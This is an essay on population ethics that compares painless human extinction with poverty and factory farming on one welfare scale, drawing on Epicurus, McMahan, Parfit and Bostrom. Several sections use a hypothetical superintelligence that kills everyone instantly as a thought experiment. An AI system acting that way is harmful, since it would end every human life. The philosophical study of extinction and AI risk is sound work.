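# Painless human extinction, human poverty and factory farming compared on one welfare scale

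## The question and what a single welfare scale assumes

Painless human extinction is a thought experiment in ethics in which every human being dies without pain, fear or warning. Philosophers use it to ask whether the end of humanity would be bad even if nobody suffered from it. In an early version from 1958, the philosopher Ninian Smart imagined a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Poverty and factory farming, by contrast, involve a great deal of pain, hunger and fear. Around 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and farmed chickens, many of them kept in crowded sheds, outnumber people several times over. Anyone who thinks that only experience matters must therefore explain whether painless extinction is worse than poverty and factory farming, and if so, why.

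The comparison matters in practice because money spent on one problem cannot go to another. Nuclear weapons first made human extinction a serious concern, and artificial intelligence has added to it. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a chance of about one in ten that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) within a hundred years. A system far more capable than people might kill everyone too fast for anyone to notice. Funders who take such estimates seriously may also care about malaria and caged hens, and they need a way to compare all three.

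### What "painless" removes and what it leaves

Painless extinction lacks much of what makes ordinary catastrophes terrible. Nobody feels physical pain in dying or terror beforehand, and nobody survives to grieve. It also lacks a harm peculiar to extinction, the despair people might feel if they knew they were the last generation. Other disasters do not cause this despair because the world carries on after them.

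Painless human extinction would still deprive everyone alive at the time of their remaining years, prevent all their future descendants from existing, and end human effects on animals. Chicken breeding and fishing would stop, and wild animals would spread into land that people had cleared. But the extinction is defined as painless only for humans. Animals in sheds would have no one to bring them feed and water, and a full accounting has to include how they die.

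Human extinction also differs from the end of all sentient life, as Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. An engineered pandemic, for instance, would probably spare distantly related animals, because genetic distance makes it harder for pathogens to cross between species. Smart's argument leaves out these animals. He meant his weapon as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that only the sum of suffering counts, and less is better. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little, so on that view killing everyone painlessly seems to be an improvement. Human extinction would end human suffering, but whether the total falls depends on what happens to every other creature that can suffer.

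"Human" also needs a definition. Finneron-Burns shows in *‘Humanity’* that people use the term in several ways, and that their views on preventing extinction often depend on which meaning they have in mind. Mogensen gives the example of billions of minds copied from human brains and running on computers long after the last human organism has died. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. The definition matters less if extinction happens in the next few decades, when almost any reading of "humanity" refers to *Homo sapiens*. On that reading, painless extinction is the death of every member of the species. Whether any AI systems outlive us, and whether they feel anything, is a separate question that could change the welfare total.

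### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the event or process in which people die out, from being extinct, the state that follows. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may dread dying and feel nothing about being dead, or dread both.

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Torres sorts the main positions by what they add to this shared view.

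*Equivalence views* hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, so if everyone freely chose to have no children and the species died out over a century, nothing about it would be bad. *Further-loss views* hold that being extinct is also bad because of what it prevents. For some people, the loss is future happy lives; for others, it is science and art, or the only creatures able to act for moral reasons. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be among the worst crimes. *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that being extinct is better than carrying on, either because life holds too much suffering or because of what humans do to the rest of nature. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn killing. David Benatar, probably the best known, wants humanity to end by ceasing to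 have children.

A catastrophe can be thought of as getting worse as it kills a larger share of humanity. Views differ on how extinction itself changes that badness. Equivalence theorists hold that it adds nothing beyond the harm already counted, further-loss theorists that it makes the catastrophe much worse, and pro-extinctionists that it makes the catastrophe less bad. The painless case is hardest for equivalence views because early death is the only thing left to object to, and philosophers disagree about whether an instant death harms the person who dies.

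### Hedonism and total utilitarianism

Hedonism is the view that welfare (how well a life or a moment goes for the one who lives it) consists only of pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience. Hedonism alone does not settle whether painless extinction would be worse than survival. A painless death adds no unpleasant moments to anyone's life, but it prevents the moments that would have followed. Judging whether that is worse requires a rule for comparing outcomes with different numbers of individuals.

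Total utilitarianism supplies such a rule: one outcome is better than another when its sum of welfare over all sentient beings is larger. In Mogensen's formal statement, outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if and only if

Σ uᵢ(x) ≥ Σ uⱼ(y)

where uᵢ(x) is the lifetime welfare of individual *i* in *x*, and each sum runs over everyone who ever lives in that outcome. Adding a life above zero always improves the outcome, and adding one below zero always worsens it. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter of an online textbook, characterises utilitarianism as both welfarist and impartial: well-being is the only thing valuable in itself, and everyone's counts equally. If animals have well-being, they belong in the sum.

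A hedonist who accepts this rule can explain how painless extinction might be worse than poverty: it might take away more happiness. But if a future with humans would contain more suffering than happiness once farmed animals are counted, extinction would raise the total, and a total utilitarian would have to agree with the pro-extinctionists about which world is better. The theory alone can't settle whether this is so without estimates of the happiness and suffering involved.

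### Four assumptions

Such an estimate needs a zero, or neutral point, at which a moment or a life is neither good nor bad for its subject. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, compare pleasure and pain with temperature. Someone who puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, eventually reports that both hands feel alike, neither hot nor cold. Different temperatures can thus produce the same neutral feeling, and they think "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" works the same way. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective Happiness*, likewise treats this neutral feeling as a natural zero. However, this is evidence about moments, and a person might judge a whole life worth living on other grounds. The zero is even harder to place for animals. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, concedes in *An Introduction to the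 Moral Weight Project* that this will make any assessment of how badly off a farmed animal is controversial.

Intensity must also be measurable. Kahneman and colleagues argue that feelings can be measured even though they are private, because psychologists routinely measure loudness and warmth, which are also private, and the curves linking a stimulus to its felt strength look similar from one person to the next. They also show how easily measurement goes wrong. In a Toronto hospital, patients undergoing a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and judged the whole procedure afterwards. The later judgements correlated with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments (0.67), but hardly with the length of the procedure (0.03). In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in for about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute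 was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients remembered the procedure more favourably.

A scale of experience therefore has to use ratings of experiences as people have them, because people can remember a more painful episode as better than a less painful one. Even if those ratings are good, a pain rated 8 is worse than one rated 4 but may not be twice as bad, and the arithmetic works only if it is. The arithmetic also assumes valence symmetry, Rethink Priorities' term for the idea that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts in opposite directions.

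A single scale also assumes that welfare can be compared between individuals. In the colonoscopy research, an observer estimated the pain of 53 patients minute by minute, and those estimates predicted the patients' own later judgements fairly well (0.71). So people seem to judge one another's discomfort on a roughly common scale. Animals can't report such judgements, and according to *Welfare and moral weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comparisons become vaguer the more two beings differ.

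Rethink Priorities accounts for differences between species with the welfare range, the distance between the best and worst momentary states an animal can have, with the human range set at 1. Equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them, but a chicken may be capable of less welfare than a person. The estimates for each species rest on indirect evidence and have wide margins of error. They also assume hedonism, though Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* puts the likely effect of choosing another theory at less than tenfold, on the ground that pleasure and pain make up much of welfare on any plausible account. The organisation calls that effect modest, but a factor of ten could easily decide whether the sum of a large positive term and a large negative one is positive or negative.

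Finally, a single scale assumes that welfare can be added up over time and across individuals. *Back to Kahneman* traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who thought pleasure came in just-noticeable units that could be counted over every moment of a life. Kahneman and colleagues reach a similar result from formal rules, giving each instant equal weight and integrating over time. Their theory applies only where someone has already judged that experience is the right thing to measure, and it covers only the total for an episode in one person's experience. Adding across people takes a further moral premise, that enough small pleasures spread over many individuals can outweigh one individual's agony. Total utilitarians accept this premise, but many other people don't.

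### The formula and its unit

With these assumptions in place, the welfare of any group is

welfare per year = number alive × welfare range × welfare level

The welfare level is where an individual stands within its range, from -1 (worst) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (best). The unit is the full-welfare year, which is one year of a human life at the top of the human range. A person at level 0.6 contributes 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 units in a year. A hen with a welfare range of 0.332 who lives at level -0.5 contributes 1 × 0.332 × -0.5 = -0.166 units. If those figures were right, between three and four such hens would cancel out one such person.

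The formula works only if the neutral point lies in the middle of the range, both for humans and for the animal. The range runs from the worst state to the best, while a full-welfare year measures only the part from neutral to the best. If the human range is 1 and the hen's is 0.332, with zero in the middle of each, the best human state is 0.5 above zero and the hen's worst state is 0.166 below it. A hen halfway to her worst state is then at -0.083. Dividing by 0.5 to convert this to full-welfare human years gives -0.166. The formula gives the same result without halving either range, because the two halvings cancel. If hens can instead suffer more than they can enjoy, and three quarters of their range lies below zero, a hen halfway to her worst state would count as -0.249.

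Published figures do not always place the zero this way. Rethink Priorities give an invented example in which a chicken's range is a tenth of a human's and a move from a cage to an aviary raises her from level -0.5 to -0.25. They credit the move with 0.0125 of a DALY a year (a disability-adjusted life year, or a year of healthy human life lost to illness or early death). The formula above gives 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, twice as much. The figures differ because the DALY framework does not allow for states worse than death, so the example treats the whole human range as positive. Rethink Priorities also set the "best" human state at the average welfare of an average person in full health, so a full-welfare year is an ordinary healthy year, well short of bliss.

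### A loss and a flow

Poverty and factory farming reduce welfare every year they continue, while extinction happens once and removes whatever welfare would have followed. Comparing them therefore requires choosing a period to count over. Suppose one event destroys 100 units of welfare once and a practice destroys 5 units every year. Over ten years, the event is twice as bad as the practice. Over twenty years they are equally bad, and over a century the practice is five times as bad.

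The welfare lost to extinction also grows with the period, so it is not fixed at 100. Eight billion people at level 0.6 produce 4.8 billion full-welfare years annually. If population and welfare stayed the same, extinction would remove 48 billion full-welfare years over ten years and 4.8 trillion over a thousand. If poverty ended within fifty years, every later century would add to the loss from extinction but not to the loss from poverty. If factory farming lasted as long as humanity did, at a constant scale, its harm and the loss from extinction would grow in proportion.

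The period being valued is separate from the date of extinction. Mogensen compares worlds that share the same past, one in which humans die out by a certain date and one in which they survive beyond it. He then values everything that may follow, so the comparison can cover millions of years even if the date is only decades away. He also considers the objection that every extinction is trivial because, if its cause had not killed everyone this year, it would have killed them slightly later. His reply borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman steps absent-mindedly in front of a bus and dies. To judge what she lost by dying, we should imagine that the crash never happened. It would be perverse to imagine instead that it crippled her and she died of her injuries a few weeks later.

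For extinction, likewise, we should imagine a world without the cause, as far as the actual past allows. This is difficult for climate change, because some warming is already unavoidable. Anyone deciding what to fund also has to account for other risks. A world that avoids an engineered virus is still at risk of nuclear war, so its expected future is shorter than the one the Earth could support, and the loss from extinction is therefore smaller.

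## What painless extinction takes from people now alive

Painless extinction would most directly take from each living person the rest of their life. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether this loss is bad for the person who dies. The classic argument that it isn't comes from Epicurus, a Greek philosopher born in 341 BC. He was a hedonist, so hedonists can't dismiss his argument for assuming a different theory of welfare.

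### Epicurus's argument

Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, advised his reader to get used to the belief that death is "nothing to us". Good and evil require awareness, he reasoned, and death ends all awareness. While we exist, death has not arrived, and once it arrives, we no longer exist. His letter leaves several steps unstated. The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills them in, roughly as follows:

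1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only unpleasant experiences are bad for her in themselves.
2. Her death is not an experience, so it is not bad for her in itself.
3. Anything else can be bad for her only by causing her to have bad experiences.
4. Her death causes her no experiences, because she no longer exists.
5. So her death is not bad for her in either way, and there is no third way for it to be bad.

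This argument doesn't apply to a painful death, because the pain is bad for the person while it lasts. But its premises give no reason to mind dying in one's sleep, and painless extinction resembles that case.

Epicurus also thought that length alone does not make a life better. The wise person, he wrote, looks for the most pleasant time and not merely the longest, as people choose the tastier food over the larger portion. Anyone who adds up welfare over time already disagrees with him about this.

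### Loss without pain

The usual reply rejects step 3. Something can be bad for a person because it keeps good experiences from her, even if it causes no bad ones. An anaesthetic is good for a patient when it spares her the pain of surgery, although she feels nothing while it works. The same drug is bad for her if it makes her sleep through a celebration she would have loved, even though she feels nothing then either.

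Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that if death is an evil, it can only be because of what it takes from us. This is called the deprivation account. Feldman (2011), in *Brueckner and Fischer On the Evil of Death*, describes what death takes as the goods we would have enjoyed if we had lived longer. To find out how bad a death is for someone, we compare her actual lifetime welfare with the lifetime welfare she would have had if she had not died then.

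The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have had 25 good years followed by five of suffering. If we put the good years at level 0.7 and the bad ones at -0.4 (the numbers are invented), she loses 25 × 0.7 - 5 × 0.4 = 15.5 full-welfare years. If instead she would have had 25 bad years followed by five good ones, her future would have been worth 5 × 0.7 - 25 × 0.4 = -6.5, and dying at 25 is better for her than living on.

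A hedonist can accept all of this. On this view, pleasant experience is the only thing good for Hilda in itself, and even a painless death is bad for her because it leaves her with less of that experience. Wareham's *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death* likewise defends the deprivation account as an answer to Epicurus, even for people who think that only pleasure and pain matter.

Nagel was not a hedonist. He describes an intelligent adult who suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mental state of a contented infant, and a carer who meets all his needs. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune for the man, although he doesn't mind it. But if he enjoys himself as much as he did before, a hedonist would have to say that he is no worse off. Nagel also thought that experience itself has positive value, whether or not it is pleasant, so life can be worth living even when the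 bad in it outweighs the good. A purely hedonist scale leaves out this value and will therefore rate hard lives lower than Nagel would.

It is hard to say when a dead person suffers her loss. Before death she has lost nothing, and afterwards she isn't there to be worse off. Nagel remarked that Shakespeare has not had more of the evil of death than Proust, although he has been dead for much longer. One solution is to deny that the loss must happen at a particular time. Hilda's actual life contains less welfare than the life she would have had, and this is true at any time. Calculating her loss requires only the total welfare of each life.

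Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, made a different argument. Nobody minds not having existed before birth, so nobody should mind not existing after death. Nagel answered that a person could not have started life much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. He admitted in a footnote that this answer didn't fully satisfy him. A hedonist can reply more bluntly that if a person could have had more happy years by starting earlier, she did miss something by starting late, even if she never thinks about it.

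### Infants and adults

On the simplest version of the deprivation account, the worst time to die is just after one's life begins, because the most years are then lost. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, calls this version the Life Comparative Account and finds this implication hard to believe. He thinks human lives begin when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably near 28 weeks of gestation, so the account makes death at that point a greater misfortune than death at age 15. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the toll of illness and early death worldwide, also relies on this account, though it counts lives only from birth.

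McMahan's alternative, the Time-Relative Interest Account, keeps the amount of good life lost but also considers the strength of the psychological ties that would have connected the person at death with herself in the years she lost. These ties include memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character. A newborn has hardly any, so the life it loses is almost like someone else's. In the formula in *Severity and death*, the badness of a death depends on *w* × *r*, where *w* is the welfare lost and *r* is the strength of the ties.

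Suppose a newborn and a 25-year-old would both have lived to 75 at level 0.6. The newborn loses 45 full-welfare years and the adult loses 30. If *r* is 0.1 for the newborn and 0.8 for the adult, the weighted losses are 4.5 and 24, which makes the adult's death a much greater misfortune. These values of *r* are made up, but the adult's weighted loss is greater whenever the adult's *r* is sufficiently higher than the newborn's.

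A total utilitarian can't weight the losses from extinction in the same way, which would halve the total if *r* averaged 0.5 across everyone alive. A dispute between McMahan and the philosopher John Broome shows why. In *The Badness of Dying Early*, Broome raises a problem for each of two readings of the account. One problem, as McMahan reports it, concerns three possible lives, written as welfare in successive periods: (1, -1, 4), (1, 1, 1) and (1). Their totals are 4, 3 and 1, so they rank in that order. But at the end of the first period, a person facing -1 and then 4 might have little interest in going on, because the bad period comes next and by the time the good one arrives she would barely be connected to who she is now. The life that stops at (1) therefore seems better than (1, -1, 4), which makes the ranking circular.

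McMahan replies that the comparisons don't form a circle, because the last one is about a person's interests at a particular time, while the others are about how good whole lives are. He says his account doesn't measure how much worse a death makes the outcome. A total utilitarian needs that measure, so she counts all of the newborn's lost years.

Someone who prefers McMahan's weights could still use them to set priorities, provided the same weights are applied to every cause. Diseases that mainly kill small children would then count for much less. Extinction would be discounted less because it kills people of every age.

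### A superintelligence that kills everyone at once

Both accounts depend on what would have happened otherwise. Mogensen follows McMahan in imagining a world without the cause of death. A war or pandemic that could have killed everyone might instead have left a few survivors in the ruins, and removing the cause removes that possibility too. Mogensen notes that the loss from extinction is therefore close to the loss from existential catastrophe in the wider sense.

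Suppose a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, kills everyone instantly and without warning. McMahan's method does not settle which cause to remove when constructing the comparison world. We could replace the system's goals with better ones, so that people live alongside a superintelligence that might cure most diseases, or remove the system itself, so that they live ordinary lives without it. McMahan sees a similar difficulty in the death of someone with a long illness, because removing the illness would also change years of the person's past. It would be just as hard to remove a system that grew out of decades of computing research without changing the past.

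Nagel observed that people call Keats's death at 24 tragic but not Tolstoy's at 82, yet if we normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy. He asked how realistic a possibility must be before missing out on it is a misfortune. The answer affects how many years each victim loses. Assuming ordinary lifespans is the cautious choice for this calculation. If people would otherwise have had ten times as many years ahead of them, the loss would be ten times as large.

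Equivalence theorists, who judge extinction only by how it happens, will disagree with one another about instant extinction. Epicureans among them will have no objection, because nobody suffers and they believe death harms no one. Those who accept the deprivation account will think it a catastrophe, because more than eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, even though none of them notices. The Epicurean view also implies that painlessly killing a sleeping hermit whom no one will miss harms nobody.

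Total utilitarians don't need to settle this dispute, because ending billions of good lives early reduces total welfare whether or not it harms the people who die. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, distinguishes "impersonal" evaluation of how good an outcome is in itself from evaluation of its effects on individuals. Epicurus's argument is about effects on individuals.

It therefore matters most on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. This view implies that painless extinction is no worse for humans than survival if Epicurus is right about death, and worse by everything living people would lose if the deprivation account is right.

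### The years lost

The UN (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), based on the same UN projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month, about one per cent less.

We assume that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, a round number. It is less than life expectancy at birth because most people have already lived a good part of their lives. With 8.3 billion people alive, extinction would take 8.3 billion × 40 = 332 billion years of life from them. Raising or lowering the assumed average by one year changes the total by 8.3 billion years. Multiplying the total by the average welfare level converts it to full-welfare years.

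| Average welfare level in the years lost | Full-welfare years lost |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 266 billion |
| 0.6 | 199 billion |
| 0.3 | 100 billion |
| 0.1 | 33 billion |
| 0 | none |
| -0.1 | a gain of 33 billion |
| -0.3 | a gain of 100 billion |

The total depends far more on the welfare level than on the population count. Lowering the welfare level from 0.6 to 0.5 changes the total by 33 billion, about ten times as much as switching between the UN and Census Bureau population figures. If the welfare level were below zero, painless extinction would count as a benefit to the people it kills, taken as a group, as in the second version of Hilda's case but on a global scale.

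An average can also hide large differences between people. It is 0.6 if everyone is at 0.6, but also if nine people in ten are at 0.7 and the tenth is at -0.3. In the second case, 830 million people have futures below the neutral point. If they too have 40 years left on average, their deaths count as a gain of about 10 billion and the other deaths as a loss of 209 billion, so the net loss is still 199 billion.

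Counting only people now alive also limits the loss. At level 0.6, it stays near 200 billion full-welfare years however long the period, because practically all of these people would have died within about 120 years anyway. Nearly all of the trillions of full-welfare years that extinction removes over a millennium would have been lived by people not yet born.

For the same reason, other dangers hardly affect it. Someone who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, but faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of dying in some other catastrophe, can still expect about 39.2 more years.

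### Killing without consent

Many people will feel that this sum misses what would be most wrong with killing everyone. It gives the death of an 80-year-old a fraction of the weight of a ten-year-old's, counts the death of someone with a miserable future as an improvement, and includes no right to stay alive.

McMahan shares part of this worry. He imagines a man who has only a day left to live and will spend it lying in bed. Painlessly killing him seems seriously wrong, although he has very little to lose. McMahan argues that it is wrong because the killer fails to respect him as an autonomous person. *The Scourges*, a paper on abortion, quotes McMahan as saying that making the wrongness of killing depend on the quality of the victim's life "profoundly offends our sense of the moral equality of persons". By this standard, whoever deliberately killed all of humanity would commit more than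 eight billion equally serious wrongs, whatever people's average welfare.

These wrongs don't count on a hedonist scale, because the victims feel nothing. They also depend on what kills everyone, although the welfare sum is the same whether it is an asteroid or an AI system. An asteroid violates nobody's rights. If an AI system is the cause, the people most open to blame may be those who built it and exposed everyone else to the risk without asking them.

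A related complaint is that utilitarians treat people as containers for welfare, who matter only for the welfare they hold. Suppose the superintelligence replaces its victims with digital minds that enjoy the same 199 billion full-welfare years the victims would have had. Total utilitarianism ranks this outcome as equal to the victims' survival, because total welfare is the same. Yet every victim has still lost what the deprivation account says death takes from them. McMahan thinks we have moral reasons both to make things better for particular individuals and to produce welfare impersonally, and that the first kind is sometimes stronger when the amount of welfare is the same. Someone who agreed with him could call the replacement worse, but would no longer be ranking outcomes by total welfare alone.

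Utilitarians usually answer the objection about consent by pointing to indirect effects. A murder leaves grieving relatives and frightened neighbours. Jones observes in *Better than the Alternative*, a thesis on Epicurus, that even on the Epicurean view a tragic death can burden those left behind. If officials could painlessly kill anyone whose future looked bad, people would live in fear of them. The officials would also make mistakes, since people usually know better than others whether their own lives are worth living. So utilitarians have good reason to support a strict rule against killing people without their consent, even though utilitarianism gives consent no value of its own.

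This reply works well for a single murder but fails for painless extinction, which leaves nobody to grieve or be afraid. If all but one person were killed, the survivor would be in an appalling position, but if that person were killed too, no human would be left for the other deaths to affect. Apart from effects on animals, the only effect left to count is the victims' direct loss of their own futures.

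If average welfare is 0.6, that loss is enormous, and a utilitarian can condemn the killing on that ground alone. If the average is -0.1, ending these lives counts as a gain, and she has no human grief or fear to weigh against it. She can insist that nobody should ever act on such an estimate, because anyone who concludes that the average human life is bad is probably mistaken. That is a good reason never to use Smart's weapon. But if the estimate were correct, and the effects on animals didn't change the balance, her theory would still imply that the world in which everyone dies is better than the one in which they live out their lives.

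## What is lost when future people are never born

Counting only people now alive, the loss from painless extinction is about 199 billion full-welfare years at level 0.6. Philosophers who call extinction the worst of all catastrophes usually have in mind a much larger loss, the lives of everyone who would have come later. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, drew attention to this loss at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is plainly the best and extinction the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the war with survivors, or between that war and extinction.

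Parfit expected most people to say that the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people is bigger than the step from that war to extinction, since the first contains nearly all the deaths. If everyone has 40 years left at welfare level 0.6, the 99% lose 197 billion full-welfare years, and the remaining 1% lose only 2 billion. Parfit thought the step to extinction was far bigger because, as The Psychologist magazine summarises his view, even a tiny group of survivors could carry civilisation on for millions of years.

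Suppose the survivors take 500 years to recover, and humanity then continues at its present size and welfare until a million years have passed. The war with survivors loses at most 500 years of human welfare, or about 2.5 trillion full-welfare years. Killing the survivors too eliminates the remaining 999,500 years, or about 5,000 trillion full-welfare years, two thousand times as much.

Parfit's answer holds only if the survivors are more likely than not to recover. If they had a one in ten chance of recovering and would otherwise die out, the war they survived would already have removed nine tenths of humanity's expected future.

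Sidgwick counted a universal refusal to have children among the worst crimes, though it would involve no killing. The last generation might have a hard old age, but nobody would die early. If Sidgwick was right about how bad this would be, it must be bad mostly because of the lives that never begin.

### Astronomical numbers

Total utilitarians agree with Parfit and Sidgwick, provided future lives would be good on average. They give each extra good life the same weight, so the loss from extinction grows in proportion to the number of lives it prevents.

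The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known estimates of that number. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote the one he calls conservative, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. He assumed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for a century. Mogensen cites a projection that multicellular life on Earth will end in 0.8 to 1.2 billion years, so the estimate assumes that people survive for about as long as multicellular life can. At level 0.6, these lives would contain 6 × 10¹⁷ full-welfare years, about three million times what people now alive stand to lose.

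Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, report two much larger figures from Bostrom: 10³² century-long lives if our descendants settle the stars, and 10⁵² if those lives are computer simulations. The larger figure matters to a hedonist only if simulated people feel something. Bostrom argued that even if 10⁵² had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰ lives (10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰). This calculation doesn't settle whether donors should take such numbers at face value.

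All three figures are estimates of how many people there could be, not of how many there will be or whether they will be glad to be alive. If the average welfare level were -0.1, the same 10¹⁶ lives would add up to -10¹⁷ full-welfare years, and a total utilitarian would have to prefer extinction by an equally large margin.

### Rival views about adding people

A small example shows where other theories disagree. Anna belongs to what may be the last generation, and her lifetime welfare will be 40 full-welfare years whether or not she has children. If she has none, humanity ends with her. If she has children, three more people will live: Ben, with a lifetime welfare of 30, Clara, with 10, and Dev, whose life is miserable, with -10. Total welfare is 40 if humanity ends and 70 if it continues, so total utilitarians favour continuing.

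On a *person-affecting view*, neither outcome is better, because Anna, the only person who exists in both, has 40 either way. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea behind such views in a well-known 1970s slogan, that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A strict version also ignores Dev, and many people can't accept that his misery is no reason against creating him. Handfield, in *A good exit*, describes a further difficulty. Almost any policy changes which people exist after a century or so. A government that spoiled the climate of the 2200s would therefore make nobody alive then worse off, as long as their lives were worth living, because they would not otherwise have existed.

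The *procreation asymmetry* corrects the verdict about Dev, because it implies that his life makes the outcome worse, while Ben's and Clara's do not make it better. If these judgements simply add up, continuing scores 40 - 10 = 30 and ending scores 40, so it would be better for humanity to end.

*Critical-level utilitarianism* subtracts a fixed amount *c*, the critical level, from each person's lifetime welfare before adding:

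value = Σ (uᵢ − c)

Defenders of a positive critical level mostly want to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. With a positive critical level, adding lives barely worth living makes an outcome worse. If *c* is 15, ending scores 25 and continuing 10. If *c* is 5, ending scores 35 and continuing 50. Continuing is better whenever *c* is below 10, the average welfare of the three people it adds.

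An objection to this view is that, with *c* at 15, Clara makes the world worse by living a life that is good for her. Mogensen thinks most wild animals would fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, even if their lives are good on balance. Removing nearly every animal from the Earth would then be an improvement, and the wildlife humans have destroyed would hardly count against us. He also considers the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by copies of human minds, many of which exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task. However pleasant those minutes are, such a short life can't contain much welfare. A future that total utilitarians might consider excellent could therefore be a catastrophe on this view.

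*Average utilitarianism* divides total welfare by the number of people. Anna alone gives an average of 40, and continuing gives 70 ÷ 4 = 17.5, so ending is better on this view. The view is unpopular because of cases like one of Parfit's, in which tyrants torment nearly everyone but would make any new children suffer slightly less. Having those children would raise the average, so an average utilitarian must call it an improvement.

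| View | Humanity ends with Anna | Humanity continues | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 70 | Continuing |
| Strict person-affecting | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| Asymmetry, if its judgements add up | 40 | 30 | Ending |
| Critical level, *c* = 5 | 35 | 50 | Continuing |
| Critical level, *c* = 15 | 25 | 10 | Ending |
| Average | 40 | 17.5 | Ending |

The verdicts for the asymmetry and for average utilitarianism are less secure than they look.

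### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the happiness people would have is a reason to create them. Among the billions of people who might come into existence, a few would surely be miserable. If misery counts against creating people but happiness doesn't count in favor of it, the last people on Earth should let humanity end.

Mogensen replies that the argument depends on an unstated premise, that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad overall. Frick calls this the decomposition principle. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry has strong reason to reject this principle, even though it sounds obvious.

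The trouble starts with what "neutral" means. Suppose that adding someone at welfare 5 left the world exactly as good as before, and that adding the same person at 6 did so too. The two larger worlds would then be equally good, although one of them is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore do better to say that a world with an extra good life is neither better than the original, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Mogensen uses a case from Broome to show what follows:

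| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because the same two people exist and they share a larger total equally. The unequal pair is no worse than Afryea alone, because it only adds a life worth living. So the equal pair can't be worse than Afryea alone either. If it were, the unequal pair, which is worse than the equal pair, would also be worse than Afryea alone. Yet moving from Afryea alone to the equal pair makes Afryea worse off, which is bad, and adds a life worth living, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up bad things. He thought it was a reason to give up the idea that good lives are neutral, but many of his critics would rather give up the decomposition principle.

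Similar reasoning, which Mogensen also applies to a case that includes a miserable life, applies to Anna's descendants. Suppose Ben, Clara and Dev would each have a life at 5. Adding those three lives is neutral, so that world is no worse than ending with Anna. Continuing gives them 30, 10 and -10 instead. If Ben's and Clara's gains outweigh Dev's loss, continuing is better than the world where all three have 5, and therefore no worse than ending. Someone who gives suffering special priority will deny that Ben's happiness can make up for Dev's misery, but that is a further claim that the asymmetry doesn't include.

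This reply blocks the argument for extinction without providing one for survival, because greedy neutrality can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Suppose Afryea would have a welfare of 5 alone, or 6 if Beom-seok also existed at 1. The second outcome can't be better than the first, even though it benefits her and adds a good life. A third outcome, in which both have 5, is better than the second because its total is higher and equally shared. If the second were better than the first, the third would be too. But the third only adds a good life to the first, which is neutral and so doesn't make it better.

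The same steps apply when humanity ends because people are killed. Suppose Anna dies painlessly and early, losing 10 units of welfare, so that her lifetime welfare is 30. If she instead lives and has children, the four people have 40, 30, 10 and -10. A world where the same four people had 30, 40, 20 and 5 would be better, with a total of 95 instead of 70. But that world only adds good lives to Anna's 30, so it isn't better than the one where she dies early and has no children. Letting her live and have children therefore isn't better than killing her either. The same reasoning applies with more people, and even the 199 billion full-welfare years that the living would lose to extinction may not be enough to make survival better.

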